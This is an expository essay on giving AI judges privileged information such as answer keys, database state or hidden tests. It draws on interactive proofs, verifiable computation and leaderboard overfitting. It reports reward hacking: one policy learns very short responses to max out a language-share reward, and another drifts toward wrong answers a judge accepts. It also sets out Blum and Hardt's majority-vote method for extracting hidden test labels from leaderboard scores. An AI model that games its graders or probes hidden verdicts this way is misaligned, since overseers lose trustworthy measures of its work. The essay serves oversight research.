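# Privileged information as a substitute for capability in AI judges

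## What it means for a judge to know more than the model it judges

An AI judge is a model or program that decides whether another model's output is good or correct. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, choose among drafts of an answer, and supply the rewards from which models learn. Rule-based checks cover a narrow range of tasks and human graders are slow, so language models now do much of this work. However, the judge may be weaker than the model it grades. One remedy is to give the judge information the other model lacks, such as the correct answer.

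In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested AI graders with and without the correct answers on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, and the researchers measured how well each grader agreed with a rule-based checker that served as ground truth. They used Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A 1.7-billion-parameter grader with the answers scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the answers and 0.98 with them. With the answers, then, the small grader did far better than a model nearly four hundred times its size did without them. It was also only about a quarter the size of the model it judged, though Qwen2.5-7B is not a frontier model.

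A grader without the answer key has to decide whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers, which for a competition problem is not much easier than solving it. A grader with the key has to decide whether the response is equivalent to one known correct answer, which may only require seeing that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number. Matching is not always easier, however. Chandak and colleagues point out that if the task is to draw a graph that contains a cycle, looking for a cycle can be easier than working out whether the drawing is the same graph as the reference.

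### Terms

The policy is the model whose outputs the judge grades. The term comes from reinforcement learning and fits best while the model is still in training. The capability gap is how much better the policy is at the task than the unaided judge, and a judge's competence is the chance that it would solve the task correctly by itself. Privileged information is anything relevant to the verdict that the judge has and the policy does not. An informed judge has this information, and a blind judge is the same judge without it. DeepSeek-V3 was tested both ways above, and the key raised its score from 0.72 to 0.98. Comparing the small informed grader with the large blind one gives a more striking result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the key because the graders also differ in size.

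The most familiar kind of privileged information is a reference answer, which someone prepares in advance for the judge to use as a comparison. A set of reference answers is an answer key. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model receives a question, the true answer and the policy's answer, and replies yes or no. For programming tasks, the same work runs each program against test cases instead of using a language model, and counts the program correct if it passes every one. Test cases are called visible if the policy can run them itself and hidden if the developer keeps them back.

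Agents, which act on other systems as well as writing text, call for different evidence. If an agent reports that it has cancelled a customer's flight, a judge with access to the airline's database can check whether the booking is still there. This is the environment state, meaning what is actually true in the system after the run. If a coding agent reports that all the tests passed, the judge can check whether it ran them by reading the execution log, a record of the agent's actions, tool calls and their results. A log does not quite fit the definition of privileged information, because the agent took part in everything recorded there, but it lets the judge check the run without relying on the agent's own account.

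### Shortcuts and facts

An answer key and a database record help a judge for different reasons. An answer key gives the judge a result, such as the answer to a sum, that a strong enough judge could work out itself. A database record shows what the database held after the agent's run, which no judge could deduce from the agent's message alone, however well it reasoned.

The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* makes the first half of this precise. Let x be the problem, y the proposed solution and v the correct verdict, and assume that x and y together settle v. Then no further information z can reduce uncertainty about v, because for a reasoner with unlimited computing power there is none left to reduce:

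I(v; z | x, y) = 0.

Real judges have limited computing power, and z may contain the result of a calculation too long for them to do. The post distinguishes auxiliary information, which we know how to produce from the problem and the solution, such as a critique or a trace of the program running, from privileged information in a narrower sense, which we do not know how to produce that way, such as the answer to a competition problem. Both kinds only save the judge computation, since x and y are assumed to determine the verdict.

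Without that assumption, the verdict can depend on the state of the database, s, as well as on x and y. Two runs can then end with the same message, "your flight is cancelled", when only one of them removed the booking. A judge that sees only the message must treat the two runs alike, so it gets one of them wrong. If nine in ten such messages are true, even a more intelligent judge with the same evidence can do no better than to accept them all and be wrong a tenth of the time.

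The main reason to distinguish shortcuts from facts is that shortcuts should become less valuable as judges become more competent, while facts need not. If judges improve along with the models they grade, answer keys may turn out to be a temporary aid, but access to the database will remain useful.

Some cases are mixed. A hidden test of whether a program sorts a list correctly is a shortcut for a judge that could have traced the code itself. But if the test also requires the program to return an empty list rather than an error message when there is nothing to sort, and the written task never mentions this, then the test also contains a fact about what the customer wanted. Among reference answers, the value of an integral is a shortcut, while the result of a laboratory measurement may be a fact.

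### Grading outputs and rewarding a policy

Much current training depends on privileged information. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the policy attempts a problem several times, an automatic check assigns each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of attempt that earn higher rewards more likely. The check usually works because the developer has the answers to the training problems. Developers hope the policy will then solve new problems whose answers nobody has.

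The most important mistake a judge can make here is a false positive, which means accepting a wrong or bad output. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from grade-school arithmetic. Three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy sets out every step correctly but adds the numbers up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge with no reference answer accepted the solution.

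Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) describe a small case in *Gained In Translation*, where they trained a model to reason in languages other than English. When they rewarded the model in proportion to the share of its response in the target language, it learned to write very short responses that scored 100 percent. They switched to a simple pass mark at 70 percent, which helped.

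False positives matter much more when the judge's verdicts are used to train the policy. If a policy is right 30 percent of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, the judge will report 37 percent accuracy on a fixed set of outputs. That error is tolerable for a benchmark, and repeating the grading doesn't increase it. In training, though, an accepted wrong answer receives the same reward as a right one. If some style of wrong answer is reliably accepted and is easier to produce than a right answer, the policy will drift towards it. The one-in-ten rate, measured on the policy's earlier mistakes, is therefore a poor guide to how often the judge will accept its new ones.

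Wang measured such a drift in a half-billion-parameter policy trained on word problems against a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge. The judge was given each problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer. Over 150 training steps, the share of the policy's answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The judge's false-positive rate, at a threshold that Wang fixed before training, rose from 0.27 to 0.86 because the policy had moved to wrong answers that this judge failed to recognise as wrong. The result comes from small models on one dataset. The judge was six times the size of the policy, so the drift does not depend on the judge being smaller than the model it grades.

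The same reasoning applies to people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the mistakes of AI research agents among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge's accuracy on past outputs is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be when its judgments are used as reward.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "privileged information" comes from statistical learning theory. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) observed that the teacher plays almost no part in standard machine learning, which supplies only examples and labels. Human teachers also give explanations, comments and comparisons. They proposed giving the learner such material during training but not afterwards. *SVM+*, Gavrilov's (2012) slides on the paper, illustrates the idea with biopsy images. During training, the learner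 receives a pathologist's written description of each image, but it must later classify images from their pixels alone.

A teacher's comments help a learner even though they are available only during training, because they indicate which examples are hard. The support-vector machine, the method that Vapnik and Vashist extended, draws a boundary between two classes and allows some error on each training example. If the boundary has n parameters and there are l examples, the learner has to estimate n + l quantities when the classes overlap. If a teacher supplied the l errors, the learner would have to estimate only n quantities, as if the classes had separated cleanly. The learner's error would then shrink roughly in proportion to 1/l rather than 1/√l.

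With AI judges, the extra information goes to the grader and affects the policy only through the reward. Sutawika and colleagues cite the 2009 paper and explicitly apply its idea to judges. They gave a judge an English reference solution when it had to compare two solutions in another language, such as Swahili, which raised its accuracy at picking the correct one from 76 to 86 percent.

A second source is a problem that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, describes an agent A that takes an action y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer B. The overseer wants that reward to track the action's real value, U(y). If B estimates U(y) well enough relative to what A can work out, A serves B's interests by maximising its reward. B may fail at this even when it is smarter than A, because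 it may lack a fact that A knows. For example, an editor may be a far better writer than a contributor and still not know that the contributor copied the story from a book the editor has never seen.

Christiano's problem concerns an overseer that knows too little. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) starts instead from the observation that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are easier to check than to do. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei notes that doing some work beforehand can make checking easier. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written test cases with ample coverage, checking any number of programs is quick. Similarly, an answer key makes it quick to check final answers in a mathematics contest.

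Wei then states a "verifier's law", that the more easily a task can be checked, the more easily developers can train an AI to do it. Verifiability here has five parts: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. If this is right, preparing privileged information is a way of making tasks trainable. But the preparation takes work, because someone has to solve the contest problem before there is an answer key, and a set of tests with "ample coverage" is hard to produce. Preparation also helps less when many answers are acceptable. Wei gives the example of a request to name a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous players is enough to check some responses but others still have to be looked up. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) goes further, concluding that a reference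 harms the judge when it is one of many acceptable outputs.

### Debate experiments reverse the gap

Many experiments on weak judges and strong models give the extra information to the strong models. They test debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. To study debate with existing models, researchers needed a way to put the judge at a disadvantage, and they often did this by hiding a text from it. The debaters read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers, and any passages the debaters quote.

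Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that this handicap is artificial. Superhuman systems are likely to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so the gap in an experiment should come from various capabilities, "not only information asymmetry". Their results support this objection. When they hid the article from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than by answering alone. On text questions where the judge and the debaters had the same information and the judge was merely a weaker model, debate brought little or no improvement. On the questions that came with an article, every judge did best when given the article without a debate.

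Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) address this objection in the design of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, get no hidden text, and the judges are lay people or models with lower benchmark scores. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while results for the weaker models were mixed. The study does not test the objection directly because it has no hidden-text condition for comparison, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of the capability gap.

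The objection still looks sound, and the difference between shortcuts and facts suggests why. A judge that has not seen a story is missing facts, which a debater can supply in one genuine quotation. Quotation will not help a judge that cannot follow a proof, because it already has the whole proof in front of it. Success at closing an information gap is therefore poor evidence about whether a method can close a capability gap. Similarly, an answer key does not make a judge better at mathematics, and a key with only final answers gives it little help with a flawed argument that happens to end in the right number.

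Anyone who wants to rely on such a judge therefore needs to know how much the extra knowledge improves its judgments, how that advantage might erode, and for which tasks the knowledge is available. The improvement can be measured by comparing the informed judge with the same judge working without the information. The advantage may shrink if a policy in training finds outputs that even an informed judge wrongly accepts, or if the information leaks, for instance through contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. An arithmetic problem comes with an answer the judge can use, but for a request for medical advice, which has no such answer, the judge may have to rely on a rubric. This is a list of criteria for that one task, often written by an expert, which the judge applies item by item.

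## Secret checks in proof systems and leaderboards

Chandak and colleagues had to measure how much an answer key helped their graders. In one case, theoretical computer scientists can prove how much a secret helps, however capable the other side is. The case comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. The prover corresponds to the policy and the verifier to the judge. The verifier may toss coins, and if it keeps the results secret, it has privileged information.

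### Two graphs and a hidden coin

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, although both graphs have six points and every point has two neighbours. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the relabelling. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because no single relabelling proves it and a graph with 20 points has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible relabellings.

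*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives a way for a weak verifier to check a claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. *Lecture 15* (Sudan and Oshman, 2009) sets out the steps. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover. The prover replies with the graph it thinks the verifier chose, and the verifier accepts if the reply is right.

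If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, shuffling either one produces the same graphs with the same probabilities. The shuffled graph then contains no information about the coin flip, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. With a new coin flip and shuffle each round, a prover making a false claim survives 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

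The verifier never works out for itself whether the graphs are isomorphic. It only has to shuffle a list of labels and compare two bits, and it knows the answer to its question because it made the question up. The coin reveals nothing about the graphs, including whether they are isomorphic, and is useful only because the prover cannot see it. A prover that could see the coin would pass every round, whether its claim was true or false.

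The one-in-a-million bound for the graphs also covers every possible strategy, so it holds however long a prover practices against the verifier. A prover that could try a million times would probably get lucky at some point, but it would learn nothing from that success that helped it the next time. By contrast, the false-positive rates that researchers measure for AI judges can climb once a policy trains against the judge, as Wang found.

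### Doing without the secret

Anything that can be proved to a verifier with secret coins can also be proved to one without them. In *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved that any interactive proof with secret coins can be converted into one in which the verifier shows the prover every coin it tosses, with at most a few extra rounds.

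For the graphs, the conversion works by counting. In *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, Arnon and Rothblum explain it for graphs without symmetries, meaning that every relabelling except the trivial one changes the graph. If two such graphs with n points are not isomorphic, the verifier in the original protocol could have sent any of 2 × n! shuffled graphs, but if they are isomorphic, there are only n! possibilities because both graphs produce the same set. The prover can therefore establish that the graphs are not isomorphic by showing that the set of possible shuffled graphs is large.

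To test this, the verifier picks and announces a random target value and a random hash function, which assigns each graph one of 4 × n! possible values. The prover has to find a graph in the set whose hash equals the target, and prove that it belongs to the set by supplying the relabelling that produces it. If the set has n! members, the chance that any of them hits the target is at most 1/4. If it has 2 × n! members, the chance is at least 3/8, because the expected number of hits is 1/2 and double hits account for at most 1/8. In 1,000 repetitions, an honest prover should succeed about 375 times or more and a dishonest one about 250 times or fewer, so a pass mark of 312 separates them almost perfectly.

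The verifier now has no secrets, but the honest prover has much more work to do. Instead of deciding which of two graphs matches a third, it has to search an enormous set for a member with a particular hash. Arnon and Rothblum note that the general conversion increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial. They also cite Salil Vadhan's proof that, if one-way functions exist, some protocols have no efficient conversion of this general kind. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. So even when a protocol could do without secrecy, secrecy can help if the prover's computing power is limited.

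Secrecy can also matter more when the verifier is very weak. The theorem concerns verifiers that can run any reasonably fast algorithm. *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* studies verifiers whose memory stays the same size however long the input is, and finds that even a constant number of secret coins lets them check a considerably larger class of claims.

Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem does not imply that AI developers could publish their answer keys. The theorem is about coin tosses, which contain no information about whether the claim is true and which the verifier can repeat whenever it likes. An answer key contains the answers, so a policy that saw it could copy them. The theorem also assumes a precise mathematical claim, a verifier that carries out its checks without error, and an honest prover with unlimited computing power. A language model judging whether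 an essay is good has no precise claim to check and may misread the essay whatever it keeps secret, and the policy has limited computing power.

In a public-coin proof, the verifier can reveal its coins, but only after the prover has committed to a claim. If the prover knew the coins earlier, it could look for a false claim that happened to pass. Similarly, a developer can publish test questions without spoiling the test if it writes them after the model is finished.

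### Checking outsourced computation

In the graph protocol, the prover may need enormous computing power. Cryptographers have also studied a more practical case, in which a client pays a worker to run a long computation and wants to know that the result is right. A cloud company might save money by returning a plausible wrong answer. Volunteer computing projects often guard against wrong answers by giving the same task to several workers and comparing the results, but the workers may collude.

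*Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) begins with a simple scheme. A client wants a worker to compute F(x), where F takes a long time to compute. Beforehand, the client picks a random input r, computes F(r) and stores the result. When x arrives, the client sends x and r to the worker in random order and asks for both answers. It accepts the answer for x only if the answer for r matches the stored one. To cheat successfully, the worker must answer x wrongly and r correctly. Because it can't tell which input is which, it succeeds at most half the time.

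The argument fails if the worker can recognise x. Chung and colleagues solve this with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without being able to read it. The worker receives two encrypted inputs that look alike and returns encrypted results that only the client can decrypt. The client can also send several encrypted copies of x along with several prepared inputs. To avoid detection when there are ten of each, a cheating worker must answer every prepared input correctly and give the same wrong result for every copy of x. Its chance of picking the right ten inputs out of twenty is about one in 185,000.

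The client's stored result, F(r), works much like an answer key for an AI judge. It lets the client check the worker without repeating the work, but the client must compute it beforehand, which takes about as long as computing F(x). The client therefore saves work only if it uses the secret for more than one input.

In the simple scheme the client cannot safely reuse r, because a worker that has identified r can answer it correctly and cheat on everything else. *Multi-Client Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation*, by Choi, Katz and colleagues, summarises a reusable scheme that Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno published in 2010. The client writes F as a circuit of simple logic gates and gives each wire two random strings, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It then scrambles the circuit so that a worker with the strings for input x can obtain the output strings for F(x) and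 no others. The client checks that the strings it gets back are ones it issued. To pass off a wrong answer, the worker would have to guess a long random string that it has never seen. For each new input the client encrypts the strings under a fresh key, and the worker runs the whole circuit on encrypted data. Because the worker never learns the strings, the client can use the same circuit again.

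However, the guarantee holds only while the worker does not find out that the client has rejected an answer. The worker can compute anything on the encrypted strings, so it can prepare a response that is correct if the first bit of a hidden string is 0 and wrong if it is 1. The worker can't read its own response, but if it learns whether the client accepted it, it learns the bit. It can repeat this for each bit, learning a 128-bit string after 128 verdicts. The attack works because the client reuses the secret while reporting its verdicts.

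Choi and colleagues call this the "selective abort" problem. Like Gennaro and colleagues, they assume that the worker cannot tell when the client rejects, and they suggest that in practice the client should stop dealing with a worker after one faulty response. They also report that other researchers found a flaw in the original proof for cases where the worker can influence the choice of inputs, so the guarantee needs an extra assumption in those cases. Chung and colleagues have the client discard its secret after a rejection and prepare a new one. To make this practical, they show how to delegate the preparation as well, though this requires a few more messages, and how to prepare replacement secrets in the background. Cryptographers have since designed schemes that remain secure even when the worker learns every verdict.

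AI developers seldom take such precautions. When they train a policy on a judge's verdicts, they report every rejection to the policy as a low reward, and they usually keep using the same answer key. The example shows that a secret can be safe in any single use and still leak through the verdicts that depend on it, although a policy in training does not plan its questions as a cryptographic attacker would.

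### Learning a hidden test from its scores

The same leak occurs in machine learning competitions, such as those run by Kaggle. Teams predict labels for a set of test items, and the organiser keeps the true labels secret and publishes each team's best score on a leaderboard. Teams can submit many times and learn a little about the hidden labels from each score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone with no skill at the task can exploit this.

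Suppose the test has 1,000 yes/no items, and a participant submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in at random. Each sheet will have about 500 right answers, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The average distance from 500, in either direction, is 12.6. If the participant flips every answer on the sheets that scored below half, all 1,000 sheets will then average 512.6 right answers. An answer on one of these sheets is therefore right 51.26 percent of the time.

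That is a tiny advantage, but the participant can add it up by taking a majority vote among the sheets on each item. Of the 1,000 votes on an item, about 512.6 will be for the right answer, again with a standard deviation of 15.8. The majority is right if this number exceeds 500. Since the expected number is 0.8 standard deviations above 500, this happens about 79 percent of the time. In general, with n items and k random sheets, the expected accuracy is about

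Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. A participant who simply kept the best random sheet would gain much less.

| Random sheets scored | Best single sheet | Majority vote after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% |

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half, which wastes half the information and gives a score of about 71 percent after 1,000 sheets. They simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The participant did not need to know which 4,000. The final answer sheet scored far above chance on the leaderboard but was right on only about half of the other 8,000 labels, as expected of random guesses.

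With exact scores, a participant could do even better by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose or fell. This would reveal all 1,000 labels after about 1,000 submissions. The majority vote is more instructive because it needs only one bit of feedback per submission, whether the sheet scored above half, so rounding the scores may not prevent the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it still works when the error in each score is as large as 1/√n, or about three percentage points on a test with 1,000 items. At the time, Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places.

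### Making a hidden test last longer

The obvious remedy is to keep a second set of labels and use it only once. Kaggle does this by computing final rankings on a private part of the test set, but this doesn't keep the public scores accurate during the competition.

In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to use the same hidden data many times. The analyst has a training set and can ask how well a model does on a hidden holdout set. Before replying, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the model's results on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have worked out alone, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a limited budget of such answers. The threshold is also slightly random,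 so the analyst can't locate it exactly.

A rule that guesses at random is right about half the time on both sets, so Thresholdout nearly always returns the training score. That score contains no information about the hidden labels, so a majority vote over many such rules gains nothing. The budget limits how often the analyst can learn that a model has overfitted, meaning it does better on the data used to develop it than on new data. An analyst whose models rarely overfit can ask very many questions.

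Thresholdout needs to run each model on both the training set and the holdout set, but participants in a Kaggle competition submit only labels for the test items. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for this situation. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most random submissions therefore reveal almost nothing, and each success makes the next one less likely. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, so there are relatively few possible sequences of feedback. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, after k submissions scored on n test items, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With ordinary scoring, the error under attack grows in proportion to √k.

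Earlier work showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions if each question can depend on the previous answers. The Ladder avoids this limit by keeping track of only the best submission so far, which means giving up accurate scores for every submission.

The protection also requires a very large test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take about a million test items, and suggests that an organiser with that many labelled items might do better to let participants train on them. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the Ladder may do better in practice. But a participant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, since every account starts without a previous best. Organisers therefore also limit daily submissions and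 disqualify people with secret accounts.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified majority-vote attack that works against the Ladder even from a single account. Adding random noise to the scores mostly neutralised the attack. The paper describes the noise as small, but its standard deviation of 3/√n is more than nine percentage points on a test with 1,000 items, which would hide most real differences between good entries. This defence is practical only for much larger tests.

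### How quickly real leaderboards wear out

These attacks show what a determined participant could do. Most participants are trying to build good models, and the evidence suggests that a hidden test stays reliable for much longer when they use it.

Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. They compared scores on the 3,600 public items with scores on the 8,400 private ones. The leading entries did slightly better on the private items, by an amount that chance could explain. If the teams had overfitted to the leaderboard, these entries should have done worse. When Blum and Hardt recomputed the rankings with the Ladder, only a few places in the top ten changed.

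*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, compares public and private scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and also finds little evidence of substantial overfitting.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. If researchers had been gradually overfitting their models to the old test sets, the improvements of recent years should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. But models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new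 ones, and by a wider margin.

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for this durability. Researchers who look at the test score only to see whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore small differences, are in effect running the Ladder by hand. As a result, little information about the hidden labels leaks into their models.

Another explanation is that competing models are very similar. Blum and Hardt noticed that the best entries in the photograph competition tended to fail on the same items, and Horia Mania and colleagues developed the point in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Two random answer sheets for a 1,000-item test disagree on about 500 items, so their scores will typically differ by around 20 through luck alone. If two models disagree on only 20 items, luck will typically separate their scores by four or five. A researcher who picks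 the best of many similar models therefore gains much less from luck than someone who picks the best of many random sheets.

Both explanations depend on how people behave, so neither is very reassuring about an automated process that optimizes the score itself. The teams in the photograph competition made about nine valid submissions each and had no reason to submit random guesses. A model in training may receive many thousands of verdicts, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including lucky guesses.

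## Judges that hold an answer key

How much an answer key helps a judge depends on what the judge can do without it, so this section starts with a judge that sees only the question and the policy's answer.

### A judge without a key

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) model such a judge as a "latent solver" that solves the problem itself and accepts the policy's answer only if the two answers match.

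Suppose each question has k possible answers, only one of them right, and the judge finds the right answer with probability c, its competence. If the policy's answer is right, the judge accepts it with probability c. If the policy's answer is wrong, the judge accepts it only if it has made the same mistake. The judge errs with probability 1 − c, so if its errors are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, it makes the policy's mistake with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

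Chen and colleagues combine the two acceptance rates into one number, the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score from the judge than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has an AUC of 1/2. When a judge can only accept or reject, the right answer wins if the judge accepts it and rejects the wrong one, and the two tie if the judge treats them alike. Adding up these cases gives

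AUC = 1/2 × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

With four options per question, a judge that solves 60 percent of the problems accepts 60 percent of right answers and 13 percent of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.73. In free text, there are so many possible answers that two independent mistakes almost never coincide, so the formula tends to (1 + c)/2 and the same judge reaches 0.80. A judge that can only guess has c = 1/k and an AUC of 1/2, which is no better than chance.

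With a correct key, the judge only has to compare two answers. If, for illustration, it gets 3 percent of these comparisons wrong, for right and wrong answers alike, its AUC is 0.97. On these assumptions, a judge that can solve 60 percent of the problems does as well with the key as a judge without it that can solve 94 percent, when the answers are free text.

The 3 percent figure is invented, and real errors are less symmetrical. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, for which official answers existed. Judged against human ratings, the model accepted about 3 percent of the wrong answers but rejected 15 percent of the right ones, for example because an answer agreed with the facts but was not specific enough for the model. These rates give an AUC of 0.91, which a judge without a key would need a competence of 0.82 to match. That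 is still much better than 0.6, but comparing long answers is evidently harder than comparing numbers.

### Where the latent-solver model fails

Chen and colleagues tested their formula on answers written by Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The judges were Haiku itself and the larger Claude Sonnet. To measure competence separately, the researchers had each judge answer the questions without a key.

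| Task | Judge | Possible answers | Competence | Predicted AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 5 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | Free text | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions | Haiku | Free text | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science | Sonnet | 4 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science | Haiku | 4 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

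They treat the prediction as an upper limit, because random noise in a judge's scores can only move the AUC towards 1/2. Four of the five results are within the limit. On research mathematics, Sonnet solved few more problems than it would have by guessing, and its verdicts were no better than chance.

The exception is Haiku on graduate science, and Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that seeing a worked answer may help a judge find the solution, making it more competent when grading than when solving alone. The other is that differences in question difficulty may have raised the AUC. Right answers are more common on easy questions, so a judge that gave higher scores to all answers on easy questions, without reading them, would have an AUC above 1/2. Comparing only answers to the same question removes this effect, and doing so lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from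 0.86 to the 0.74 in the table. This was impossible for the science questions because Haiku had answered each of them only once.

The weakest assumption is that the judge and the policy make independent mistakes. Models learn from similar text and often go wrong in similar ways. If a judge with a competence of 0.6 made exactly the policy's mistake every time it failed, it would accept 40 percent of wrong free-text answers instead of almost none, and its AUC would drop from 0.80 to 0.60. Shared mistakes may be why Haiku did so badly on the factual questions, where it was grading its own answers. It had solved more of them than Sonnet but was the worse judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a study of 37 models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own model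 family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

In other cases the model underestimates the judge's ability. If an answer gives a speed in kilograms, for example, a judge can reject it without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the model only to questions with a single answer, where the judge has no rubric, outside evidence, or easy check of this kind.

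A more serious problem is that the latent-solver model predicts the wrong kind of error. In free text, a latent solver should reject nearly every wrong answer and fail mainly by rejecting right answers it could not find itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models grade one another's solutions without reference answers and found something closer to the opposite. Most judges accepted well over 70 percent of right answers. But Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17 percent of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

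The solutions suggest why. Strong models tended to carry an early mistake through consistently, so the result looked sound. Weaker models' errors were easy to spot because the models contradicted themselves. Judges apparently do not form an independent opinion of the problem when they read a persuasive solution. The AUC does not show this because it depends only on the difference between the two acceptance rates. For training, though, it matters a great deal whether a judge's errors are false negatives or false positives, and these results suggest that false positives become more common as the capability gap grows.

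Even so, Zhou and colleagues' results support the central idea that judging ability depends on solving ability. The two rose together across their models, most clearly on medium-difficulty problems. Some judges also wrote out their own solution for comparison. But on the hardest problems, more capable judges barely outperformed weak ones.

Anyone who uses the formula also needs a realistic value for c. Sonnet scored 0.84 on the graduate science questions when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished. When they counted unfinished questions as failures, Sonnet scored 0.63 on that set and 0.55 on a similar but less widely circulated one. A published benchmark score may therefore make a judge look much safer than it is.

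Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial to see what happens when a judge fails their test. An optimiser revised an agent's written instructions, and different judges decided which revisions to keep. On mathematics, with two runs per method, the final score was 0.35 with random decisions, 0.36 with decisions based on the true answers, and 0.24 with a judge whose AUC was 0.43.

### Grading finance questions with and without a reference

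The most direct evidence of what an answer key adds comes from *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025). They had financial professionals write 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question was how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. They also used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, after correcting its reference answers.

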